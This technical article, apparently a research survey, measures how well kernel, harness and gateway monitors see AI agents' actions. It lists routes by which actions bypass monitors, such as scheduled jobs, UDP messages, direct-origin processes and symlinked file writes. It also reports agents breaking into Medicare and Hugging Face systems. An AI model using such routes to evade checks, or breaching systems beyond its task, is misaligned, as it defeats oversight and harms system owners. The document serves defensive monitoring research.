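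In November 2026 the security company Sysdig released a product that combines kernel monitoring with code inside the harness. Sysdig claimed that the kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent writes in its log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the figure as "early insight" from the product and gives no sample size or method.

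The number is plausible but hard to interpret. A command that compiles a large program can start hundreds of processes, while a harness that reads a file with its own code may start none, so an average of seven could come from a few large builds. In the report task, the single logged command started two processes, a shell and Python, and neither was suspicious in itself.

To check the claim, an outsider would need the agent logs and kernel records from the same sessions. Sysdig would also have to say which agents and tasks it included, what it counted as one logged action, and whether it excluded the harness's own background processes. The median and the spread would be more useful than the average alone. The share of processes that an analyst cannot match to any logged action would be better still, because every process could match a logged action even if processes far outnumber log entries.

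Sysdig's chief technology officer, Loris Degioanni, argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but cannot rewrite its interactions with the system. He calls the agent's account "useful context" but not evidence. Sysdig also collects that account, and treats a disagreement between it and the record of the agent's system interactions as a detection.

### What the kernel record lacks

Kernel events usually leave out the data a program wrote or sent. AgentSight and AgentLoupe recover some of it at the encryption library, but only when a program uses the functions they have hooked. AgentLoupe also caps each captured piece of text at roughly 128 kilobytes and marks the record when text is missing. For file contents, Zheng and colleagues recommend using separate code-checking tools rather than extending ActPlane.

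Filtering by process tree removes most events from unrelated programs, but it also removes events from a cron job that the agent has planted. Labels on files let the monitor recover those events, but the labels can spread to programs that have little to do with the agent. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often their labels create false links or miss real ones, so an investigator should treat a label as a strong lead, not as proof that a particular prompt caused an action.

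All of these systems depend on a trustworthy kernel. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker has no kernel privileges, and ActPlane's threat model excludes attackers who can load eBPF programs. The usual precaution is to run the agent as an ordinary user and start the sensor first. That is reasonable on a managed server but harder on a laptop where a developer gives the agent administrator rights. Kernel compatibility can also be a problem. Toyoda and colleagues had to use a specific version of Linux for their test because ActPlane's programs failed to load on two others.

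A local kernel sensor also misses work on remote machines. If an agent asks an online service to delete a customer's records, capturing the request before encryption can show what the agent asked for, but not whether the service deleted them. Confirming the deletion requires the service's own records or a sensor on its machines.

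## Measuring which actions reach the monitor

Both kinds of monitor miss some actions, and only a test can show how much a particular product misses. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, software for such tests, and published their results in a November 2026 preprint. They tested monitors in different positions with the same 15 actions, then compared each monitor's records with those of a separate kernel sensor.

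### How to calculate coverage

In a test like this, let C be the number of actions that the monitor examined, whether it then allowed or denied them. Let B be the number that took effect without any examination. Then

coverage = C / (C + B).

An action that a firewall prevents counts as neither examined nor unexamined. If C actions were examined, B were not, and the records leave another I unresolved, coverage lies between C / (C + B + I) and (C + I) / (C + B + I). For example, with 7 actions examined, 6 unexamined and 2 unresolved, coverage is between 47% and 60%.

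B is hard to find because the monitor has no record of those actions. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a similar ratio of records found to records expected. It warns against taking the expected number only from the observed records, because that leaves missing records out of the denominator. A gateway that logged 7 of 15 actions would then score 7 out of 7. Even with a sound denominator, the ratio covers only the events that someone expected, so it cannot prove that nothing else happened.

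Coverage also doesn't measure how much each record contains. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. The log covers the call, but an auditor could not reconstruct what the agent did.

### Fifteen paths for an action

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 action paths, the routes by which an agent's action can take effect. They fall into five groups:

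- **Tool calls.** The harness can run a tool inside its own process. It can also call a tool server over HTTP, through standard input and output, or through some other local channel.
- **Programs.** A tool call can start a subprocess, some processes keep running in the background, and an agent can leave a job with a scheduler such as cron. Other operations, which the study calls "direct-origin", start without a tool call.
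- **Network traffic.** A program can open a connection itself or send its traffic through another program on the same machine.
- **Less obvious exchanges with tools and agents.** A script can contain a tool call of its own, and an agent can delegate work to another agent. A harness can send a tool server messages that are not tool calls, such as a request for a document, and a server can send requests back to the harness.
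- **Model output.** Other software can act on a reply without any tool call, as when a chat window loads an image from an address that the model wrote.

### Eight places for a monitor

The study compares eight arrangements. In the first, the harness runs with no monitor. The next three use a gateway. The simplest gateway handles only calls to HTTP tool servers and leaves the rest of the network open. A stricter version adds a network rule that blocks all outbound connections the policy doesn't allow. The strictest also puts every tool server, including local ones, behind the gateway.

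Three more arrangements work at the harness: its own permission checks, those checks plus an HTTP gateway, and policy code inside the agent's process. The remaining arrangement is a monitor in the kernel.

Toyoda and colleagues used each design to work out which paths the monitor should be able to check. The three harness arrangements share a column here because their expected results are identical. "Depends" means the answer varies with the configuration.

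| Path | HTTP gateway | Gateway and network rule | Gateway for all tool servers | Harness arrangements | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the harness process | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| HTTP tool server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server (two paths) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subprocess | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Prevented | Prevented | No | Yes |
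| Tool call inside a script; non-tool message | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Model output without a tool call | No | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Direct-origin operation; local go-between; background process; request from a tool server | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scheduled job | No | No | No | No | Depends |

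An HTTP gateway should check one path, the harness arrangements should check five, and a kernel monitor should check 13. Scheduled jobs and the four paths in the second-to-last row bypass every arrangement outside the kernel.

A "yes" in the kernel column means less than a "yes" in the other columns. Harness permissions can check the tool name, arguments and session of a tool call. A kernel monitor can check a file path or network address and the process's history, but not which tool or session was involved. Policy code inside the agent's process receives the argument values but not the tool name or session.

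The table's column for harness permissions with a gateway seems to understate coverage. It gives "no" for a tool call inside a script, yet a gateway alone may check that call, depending on the setup. Adding permission checks should not remove anything the gateway could examine, so "depends" seems the better entry. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining monitors outside the kernel gives a reviewer more information about each action but no extra coverage. That is right for the five paths that only a kernel monitor can reach, but too strong for the rest.

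Most of the classified products are gateways or work at the harness. ActPlane was the only kernel-level product found that could be tested. Many of the classifications rest on documentation alone, so they show where a product is meant to operate but not what a particular installation checks.

### How the test works

guardscope drives a real harness but replaces the model's decisions with a fixed script. Every run therefore attempts the same 15 actions, and a difference between two monitors cannot come from the model having chosen something else. One run goes as follows:

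1. The test software sets up the harness, the monitor and the network.
2. It attempts an action that the loaded policy must deny. The run continues only if the monitor refuses the action and the refusal appears in the collected records.
3. It opens a measurement window. No product under test can open or close this window.
4. It carries out the 15 actions.
5. It closes the window and collects the records from the harness, the monitor and Tracee, the independent eBPF sensor.
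6. It compares the records and assigns an outcome to each action.

The second step prevents an unfair result. A monitor's software can be running before its rules take effect, and actions in that interval would look as if they had bypassed a working monitor.

To match records, guardscope attaches an identifier to each tool call, either in a field of the MCP message or in an HTTP header. The monitor has to copy the identifier into its decision record. It can get the identifier only from the message, so a record with an invented identifier is easy to spot.

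Actions that avoid the monitor produce no decision record, so there is no identifier to match. guardscope identifies these actions by choosing their targets in advance. If only one test action writes to a certain file, a kernel record of a write to that file identifies the action.

The comparison works roughly like this:

| Monitor's decision | Effect in the kernel record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
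| Allowed | Present | Checked and allowed |
| Denied | Absent | Checked and denied |
| Denied | Present | Failed denial |
| None | Present | Bypassed |
| None | Absent because another mechanism blocked the action | Prevented |

guardscope labels an action "indeterminate" when the records do not settle its outcome. It also reports any kernel event of a kind the monitor should have examined but that matches no decision. Treating such events as background noise would hide the very gaps the test is looking for.

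### Confirming that a denial worked

A "denied" log entry proves only that the product recorded a refusal, so guardscope counts the action as denied only if the kernel sensor recorded no sign of it.

Test results are easiest to interpret when the monitor decides before an operation runs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each system call before the kernel executes it, so that a denied call never takes effect. If an independent sensor records a file write that the monitor denied, the denial failed.

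A missing effect is evidence only if the sensor would have recorded the effect had it occurred. A tester can check this by running the same action with no monitor installed and confirming that the sensor records it. The tester also needs proof that the agent attempted the action, because a script that crashed early would also leave no effect. In guardscope, the harness's records identify each attempt.

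Monitors that stop a process after it starts are harder to score. On the test machine, ActPlane ran in a mode that uses tracepoints, which are fixed places in the kernel where a program can observe events. In the design that Zheng and colleagues describe, ActPlane can use tracepoints to kill a process after an operation, but it needs a different kernel mechanism to block the operation beforehand. In the guardscope test, ActPlane denied only one action, the start of a new process, by killing the process at execution. The kernel may record that start even when the kill succeeds, so a more convincing test would check for a later effect, such as a file that the process would have written.

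### What the runs found

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight arrangements with a harness called Pi. For the gateways, they used agent-os-kernel, part of Microsoft's agent governance toolkit. Despite its name, agent-os-kernel is not a kernel monitor. They used Pi's own mechanisms for the permission checks and the in-process policy, and ActPlane as the kernel monitor.

Seven of the 15 actions were calls to HTTP or local tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or used the network directly.

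| Arrangement | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP gateway | HTTP tool calls | None | Local tool calls and the eight other actions |
| Gateway and network rule | HTTP tool calls | Two network actions | Local tool calls and six other actions |
| Gateway for all tool servers | Seven tool calls | Two network actions | Six other actions |
| Harness permissions | Seven tool calls | None | Eight other actions |
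| Harness permissions and gateway | Seven tool calls | None | Eight other actions |
| In-process policy | Seven tool calls | None | Eight other actions |
| ActPlane | Seven other actions | None | Seven tool calls and one network action |

Harness permissions with a gateway covered 7 of 15 actions (47%). ActPlane also covered seven, but none of the same ones. A vendor that published only the percentage would leave out the more useful result, which is the list of actions covered.

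With every tool server behind the gateway, the monitor checked seven actions and the network rule prevented two without examining them. The other six took effect unexamined, so coverage by the formula above was 7 out of 13, or 54%. With harness permissions and an ordinary gateway, eight actions went unexamined.

### What a combination would cover

Harness permissions with a gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would cover 14 of 15 actions, or 93%. This total combines two separate runs, so coverage with both installed could be lower if the products interfered with each other. The runs also provide no evidence about paths outside the test.

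The remaining action was a message sent over UDP, a network protocol that lets a program send data without first opening a connection. ActPlane has a hook for opening a connection but none for sending a UDP message. The network rule prevented this action in the gateway runs. If a company added that rule to the combination, none of the 15 actions would take effect unexamined, though this is again a calculation rather than a test result.

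Closing off paths can therefore be an alternative to monitoring them. *Kairos* (2026) takes this further by placing the agent in an isolated environment where every event entering or leaving must pass through the monitor. Coverage is then the same whether the agent acts through a tool call or a script, provided the environment has no other exit. A tester would have to check this by trying to get out by other routes. Harm from the text of the agent's replies is outside the scope of *Kairos*.

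### Where the expected and measured results differ

In the expected results, the three harness arrangements can check subprocesses, but the actions that started processes in the test bypassed all three. These results are compatible because the test covered only four paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through standard input and output, direct network connections and direct-origin operations. The processes must therefore belong to the direct-origin group, which the harness arrangements were not expected to check.

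The agent requests the command `python3 refresh.py` from the report task through a tool call, and the harness hook receives it. The runs therefore do not show that a hook would miss this command. They also do not confirm the "yes" for subprocesses, because no test action took that path.

A kernel monitor should be able to check both kinds of tool call in the test, but ActPlane checked none of the seven. Toyoda and colleagues say that their runs confirmed the expected outcomes, including those for the kernel, but they also say that ActPlane's coverage fell below what its position allows. The second statement is more accurate. The kernel column shows what a product could check with the right hooks, so a buyer should treat it as an upper limit.

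Zheng and colleagues similarly promise only that ActPlane will check every event "delivered to a configured hook". The missing UDP hook explains one of the eight bypassed actions. The other seven, all tool calls, are harder to explain because an HTTP call needs a connection, and ActPlane has a hook for connections. The calls may have used a connection that was already open, which would not have produced a new connection event.

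### Whether a file edit can be unseen

All the test's file writes bypassed the harness arrangements, but many harness monitors do receive file edits as tool calls. Anthropic documents a Claude Code hook that checks a file's path before the Edit or Write tool runs and blocks changes to protected files such as `.env`, which often holds passwords. GitHub's developer documentation gives a similar example of a hook that can refuse shell commands and requests to write or delete files.

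Such an edit should count as seen, because the monitor received the request, including the path, and had a chance to stop it. guardscope wrote files by a different route, which produced no request for the harness to check.

Anthropic warns that Claude can change files with shell commands as well as with its Edit and Write tools, and a hook limited to those two tools does not receive the shell commands. For companies that need to check every file change, it suggests a hook that scans the project's files once per turn. The scan runs too late to prevent a change, and it would miss a file that the agent created and deleted within the same turn. Another suggestion is to list changed files with Git after each shell command, but by default the list omits files that Git is configured to ignore, which often include `.env`.

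A hook can also receive a request without examining the resulting write. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traces a tool call through five steps on its way to the program that carries it out. The harness packages the arguments, other software passes them along, and the program interprets them again. Any of these steps can change the call, so the executed action may differ from the one the hook approved. For example, a symbolic link is a file name that points to another file. If `notes.txt` points to `.env`, a hook that compares only the requested name with a list of protected files could allow a write that changes the passwords in `.env`.

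A test report could avoid arguments over what counts as "unseen" by recording, for each action, whether the monitor examined the request and whether it examined the effect. For an ordinary edit, the report would show that the monitor examined the request but not the effect. An action would be unseen in every sense only if the monitor examined neither.

### From 15 test actions to an agent's working day

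Toyoda and colleagues chose their 15 actions to exercise certain paths, not to represent how often agents use them. So the 47% coverage they report for harness permissions with a gateway does not mean that setup would examine 47% of a company's agent activity.

Suppose a share t of an agent's actions are tool calls and the rest resemble the other actions in the test. The results would then imply

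coverage of harness permissions and gateway = t,

coverage of ActPlane = 7/8 × (1 − t).

| Share of tool calls | Harness permissions and gateway | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 47%, as in the test | 47% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | 79% |

Either product could look far better than the other, depending on the agent's work. How a tester counts actions matters just as much. Sysdig claims that there are seven processes for each logged action, though this is unverified. If every process and every logged action counted once, t would be one in eight and harness permissions would cover about 13% of actions, even though a hook might have examined every command that started those processes.

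A company can estimate t from its own agents by recording ordinary sessions with an independent sensor and sorting the actions by path. It would have to choose the counting rule first, since a rule picked afterwards could favor either product.

### Other limits of the study

Eleven of the 15 paths had no test action, including four of the five that only a kernel monitor should be able to reach. The expectations for the untested paths may well be correct, but they are based only on reasoning about the designs.

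A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi with the HTTP gateway, which is some evidence that the study's results do not depend on one harness. However, a gateway sits outside the harness, so the choice of harness should matter least there. The permission checks and in-process policy ran only on Pi, and another harness could route its tools differently. The counts also matched on two types of processor for five of the eight arrangements. That agreement shows that the test is repeatable, but because the script was fixed, it does not show how coverage varies when a model chooses the actions.

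Toyoda and colleagues used AI agents to help analyze the products' source code and build the tests, and say they checked the results themselves. They published the software, and each run records the exact versions it used, so another group can repeat a run and compare the outcomes.

The reference sensor can fail too. *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that in rare cases the kernel fails to run an eBPF program when the relevant event occurs. Isovalent (2024), a company that develops eBPF software, warns that after a kernel update, a sensor that relies on the kernel's internal functions may fail to attach, attach but record no events, or read the wrong data. A failure to attach is easy to notice, but if the sensor attaches and records nothing, an action that the monitor tried and failed to block could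 look blocked, and an action that bypassed the monitor could go unrecorded.

guardscope requires a health report from its sensor in every run, which should catch a sensor that has stopped. To detect one missing type of event, a tester should also perform a known action of each type and confirm that it appears in the record.

Finally, the study did not test whether the products correctly identify harmful actions. The in-process policy and ActPlane each denied one of the measured actions. A product could allow every harmful action and still have 100% coverage, so recall needs a separate test.

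### Results that would count against each view

The eight bypassed actions are evidence against relying only on requests. The harness permissions and the gateway were working and examined every tool call, but files still changed and data still left the machine without any check. Tool-level monitors also did poorly on indirect violations in ActPlane's own evaluation, which supports the same conclusion.

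Advocates of request monitoring could object that these tests deliberately include unusual routes. To test that objection, an independent sensor could record file writes and connections during ordinary work, and each could be compared with the requests the monitor examined. The case for request monitoring would be much weaker if many of them matched no request, or only a vague one such as `python3 refresh.py`. If nearly every important effect matched a request that described it accurately, there would be much less reason to use a kernel monitor.

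ActPlane missed seven tool calls, which is evidence against the claim that running a monitor in the kernel is enough to give it broad coverage. This is weak evidence about kernel monitors in general, because ActPlane is a single early product and its developers could add hooks. A better test would use several kernel monitors with hooks for network messages and local tool servers. If they still missed the calls, the expectation of broad coverage from the kernel would look wrong.

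A kernel monitor with complete coverage would still be of limited use if it recorded only encrypted messages to a tool server, because it could not distinguish a request to read a customer's record from a request to delete it.

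## Counting the harmful actions a monitor misses

A monitor can miss a harmful action either because it never observed the action or because it observed the action but didn't flag it. A test should count these misses separately, because an extra hook can help only with the first kind and a better classifier only with the second.

### How coverage limits recall

Suppose H harmful actions take place, the monitor sees S of them, and it flags F. It can flag only what it sees, so

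recall = F / H = (S / H) × (F / S).

S / H is coverage, the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor. F / S is recall, the share of those actions that the monitor flags, which is what a classifier test usually measures.

For an example, take 47% as the coverage, the share of guardscope's test actions that harness permissions and a gateway checked, and assume that the classifier catches 96.5% of the harmful actions it receives. Overall recall is then 0.47 × 0.965, or about 45%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the result would be:

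| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Unseen | 530 |
| Seen but unflagged | 16 |
| Flagged | 454 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise 96.5% even though the product missed more than half of the harmful actions. Halving the classifier's errors would raise overall recall to only 46%, while raising coverage to 60% would bring it to 58%.

The calculation assumes that harmful actions take the same mix of paths as the 15 test actions, which is doubtful. Recall would be 96.5% if every harmful action were a tool call, and zero if an attacker used only direct network connections. The calculation also assumes that the classifier performs as well in use as in its test, and that both percentages are based on the same definition of an action.

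### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

In 2026 Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's auto-mode classifier. The classifier has a fast first stage that is biased toward blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first stage flagged.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions from real sessions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
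| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The 17% figure is about 9 misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 generated attempts, the interval runs from about 4% to 7%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily approved a force-push, which overwrites the shared history.

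The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder for a classifier to recognize, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

These error rates also describe only the classifier's decisions. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that developers can review them through version control. Even an accurate classifier would therefore miss a harmful edit to these files.

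Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an outside test that used 128 ambiguous scenarios from deploying and running software. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits that bypassed the classifier, so the 81% combines actions that never reached the classifier with actions it failed to flag. For that reason, and because the scenarios were chosen to be ambiguous, the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

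Anthropic reported newer results in August. In one study, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but the 7% includes attacks Apollo had already shared with Anthropic. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

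### What a test with no misses can support

Suppose a monitor has a true miss rate of p. It catches each harmful action with probability 1 − p, so it catches all of n independent actions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score in 48 trials, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06.

If the monitor missed more than about 6% of harmful actions, it would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. That 6% is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. The true rate could be anything below it, including zero.

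A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

For 48 trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 6.25% on the miss rate. To support a claim that a monitor misses less than 1% of harmful actions, a test needs about 300 trials without a miss. A claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000. The rule applies only when there are no misses.

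The 48 attacks that Aegis blocked were not independent trials. Yuan and colleagues used 11 database attacks, 11 prompt injections, 8 shell attacks and 18 others in four smaller categories. Three attacks placed harmful text in nested fields, at depths of 9, 20 and 50 levels. Aegis reads down to 32 levels, so once it had found the text at level 9, it was almost certain to find it at level 20, and the second success added very little evidence.

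If each of the seven categories counted as a single trial, a perfect score would still allow a miss rate of up to 35%. That is too pessimistic, since attacks within a category do differ, but 6% is too optimistic. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of attack that the test left out. For data exfiltration, the test had only two attacks, and catching both would allow a miss rate of up to 78% even if they were independent.

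Repeating the same attack creates a similar problem. According to Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but 4% if only the 72 scenarios were independent.

This test also provides little evidence about the classifier's recall. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so the models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier. Measuring recall requires an agent that attempts the harmful action.

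### Whether small gaps add up

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that even very high coverage is inadequate for agents. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the paths by which an agent can act. McCann gives each action a 1% chance of going unseen and treats the actions as independent. The probability of at least one unseen action among n is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

A monitor with 99% coverage has a 63% chance of missing at least one action out of 100, and a 99.996% chance of missing at least one out of 1,000. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions in one task, so McCann concludes that such a monitor will almost inevitably miss something.

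The arithmetic is right, but the argument uses a share of paths in place of a share of actions. The two are interchangeable only if agents use all paths equally often. The formula also assumes that the path taken by each action is independent of the paths taken by the others. Real agents tend to use the same few paths repeatedly.

Suppose there are 100 equally common paths, the monitor covers all but one, and each task spreads its 100 actions evenly over ten paths. Only 10% of tasks use the uncovered path, but each of those tasks takes ten actions through it.

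| | Independent actions | Ten paths per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unseen action | 63% | 10% |
| Average unseen actions per task | 1 | 1 |
| Average in the affected tasks | 1.6 | 10 |

The number of actions a monitor misses depends on how often the agent uses the uncovered path. An agent that needs the path for a daily job would produce unseen actions every day, while one that never uses it could run for years without any. A reviewer therefore learns more from knowing which path is uncovered than from the 99% coverage figure.

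McCann's formula also counts all unseen actions, most of which may be harmless. But an attacker who looks for the gap may need far fewer than 100 actions to find it. The 63% figure can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the agent works and whether someone is trying to avoid the monitor.

McCann proposes software in which a program can act only by submitting a description of each intended effect to a single checkpoint, which carries it out or refuses. This design would eliminate unseen actions, but McCann acknowledges that the checkpoint would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. Most existing agent software would also need to be rebuilt.

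### Planted actions

In live use, nobody has a complete list of the harmful actions, so a company has to estimate how many its monitor misses. One method is to plant harmless actions that the monitor ought to flag. For example, a tester could have an agent send a file of invented customer records to the tester's own server. Toyoda and colleagues plant one forbidden action before each guardscope run to confirm that the monitor is working.

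To measure recall, the tester needs to carry out many planted actions over different paths, without warning the people who run the monitor. The tester also needs a reference record to confirm that each action took place. If the record confirms 60 planted actions, and the monitor examined 40 of them and flagged 38 of those, then coverage is 67% (40 of 60), recall on the examined actions is 95% (38 of 40), and overall recall is 63% (38 of 60).

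The result applies only to the kinds of harm the tester thought to plant. It can also be too favorable if the invented records are easy to recognize, or if the vendor knows about them and writes a rule to catch them.

### Reviewing a sample of unflagged sessions

Another method is to draw a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm and have people look for harm in them. Suppose a monitor has correctly flagged 20 harmful sessions and left 10,000 other sessions unflagged. Reviewers read 300 of the unflagged sessions and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged sessions, or 100, could be harmful. The monitor's recall, counted by session, could therefore be anywhere from 17% (20 of 120) to 100%.

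Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily where harm is likelier, for instance among sessions with network connections that match no tool call. They then have to scale each group separately. If group g has N_g unflagged sessions and reviewers find x_g harmful ones among the n_g they read, the estimated number of missed sessions is the sum over all groups of

N_g × x_g / n_g.

The sample has to include sessions that nobody has already flagged. From May to June, Anthropic compared real sessions and found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions involved serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged every session in the comparison, so the comparison cannot show how many harmful sessions the pipeline missed.

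Reviewers also make mistakes. *Soei* (2026), a study of programming agents, used random samples of 30 episodes to audit rules for judging whether an agent had checked its own work. The reviewer at first overlooked some genuine checks because they did not look like tests. In a later version, the reviewer found that a file copied to a server had been counted as a successful run of the changed script, a mistake visible only in the raw sequence of tool calls.

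For the same reason, reviewers of a security monitor should work from the reference record, not from the monitor's own log.

### Estimating misses from two sensors

Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Applied to monitors, it uses the overlap between two sensors to estimate how many harmful actions both of them missed. Suppose one sensor detects n₁ harmful actions, another detects n₂, and m appear in both lists. If the sensors detect actions independently, the share of the second list that the first sensor also caught, m / n₂, estimates the first sensor's recall, n₁ / N. The total number of harmful actions is therefore approximately

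N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Anthropic's August study provides a way to check this, because the true total is known. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers caught 143 of the commands and the classifier caught 937, with 137 caught by both. From these counts alone, the formula gives:

| | Estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
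| Dangerous commands | 978 | 1,053 |
| Missed by both | 35 | 110 |
| Classifier's recall | 96% | 89% |

The estimate is too favorable because the misses were not independent. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed.

The extreme case is a blind spot that both sensors share. Suppose 40 of 100 harmful actions take a path that neither sensor can observe. If each sensor independently catches half of the other 60, each list has 30 entries and 15 appear on both. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, so the estimate omits the 40 actions on the hidden path. A gateway and a harness hook are a risky pair because five of guardscope's paths bypass every arrangement outside the kernel.

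Pairing a hook with a kernel sensor reduces that risk but can make the estimated total far too high, because two sensors that mostly observe different paths produce lists that barely overlap. In guardscope's runs, harness permissions and ActPlane checked no actions in common, so the formula would require division by zero. A tester should therefore apply the formula only to paths that both sensors can observe, and use planted actions on the rest.

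### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then got the portal's server to carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

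Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give the dates:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
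| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

After learning that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to detect the breach, and Services Australia learned of it only from OpenAI.

Less is known about what monitoring was in place. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described an OpenAI system that reviewed internal coding agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. The system covered "standard internal deployments". The Medicare breach happened during "internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia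 hack, wants to rebuild trust*. It is not publicly known whether the system covered training and evaluation runs.

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon told a parliamentary hearing in October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said this let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. His statement suggests that monitoring has improved since June but does not establish what monitoring was running then.

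Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

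The public record therefore does not show whether the agent's actions were unseen, unflagged, or not monitored at all, so it would be wrong to cite the case as a monitor's failure. The evidence about the Hugging Face attack is clearer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI's report shows that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers in charge.

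OpenAI's search for similar incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. A small random sample would be much cheaper but almost useless for events this rare. If 1,000 of a billion runs contained a breach, a sample of 300 runs would have about a 0.03% chance of including one.

A full search can miss incidents too. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. That result is more reassuring the higher the search's recall. Anthropic could estimate recall by adding invented transcripts of breaches and counting how many the search finds.

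## False positives and the rarity of harmful actions

A monitor could catch every harmful action it observes by flagging everything, so a recall figure is of little use to a buyer without the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable actions that the monitor flags. Because nearly all of an agent's actions are acceptable, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than genuine ones.

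### From error rates to precision

Let b be the share of actions that are harmful, r the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of N actions, the monitor raises N × b × r true alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones, so

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The monitor has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.2%, the rate that Yuan and colleagues measured for Aegis. An average day looks like this:

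| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 1,200 | 1,209 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 98,790 | 98,791 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,209 alarms, 9.5 are genuine, so precision is 0.8%. Perfect recall would leave precision at 0.8%, and halving the false-positive rate would raise it only to 1.6%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 acceptable actions.

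Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The monitor classifies 98.8% of the actions correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

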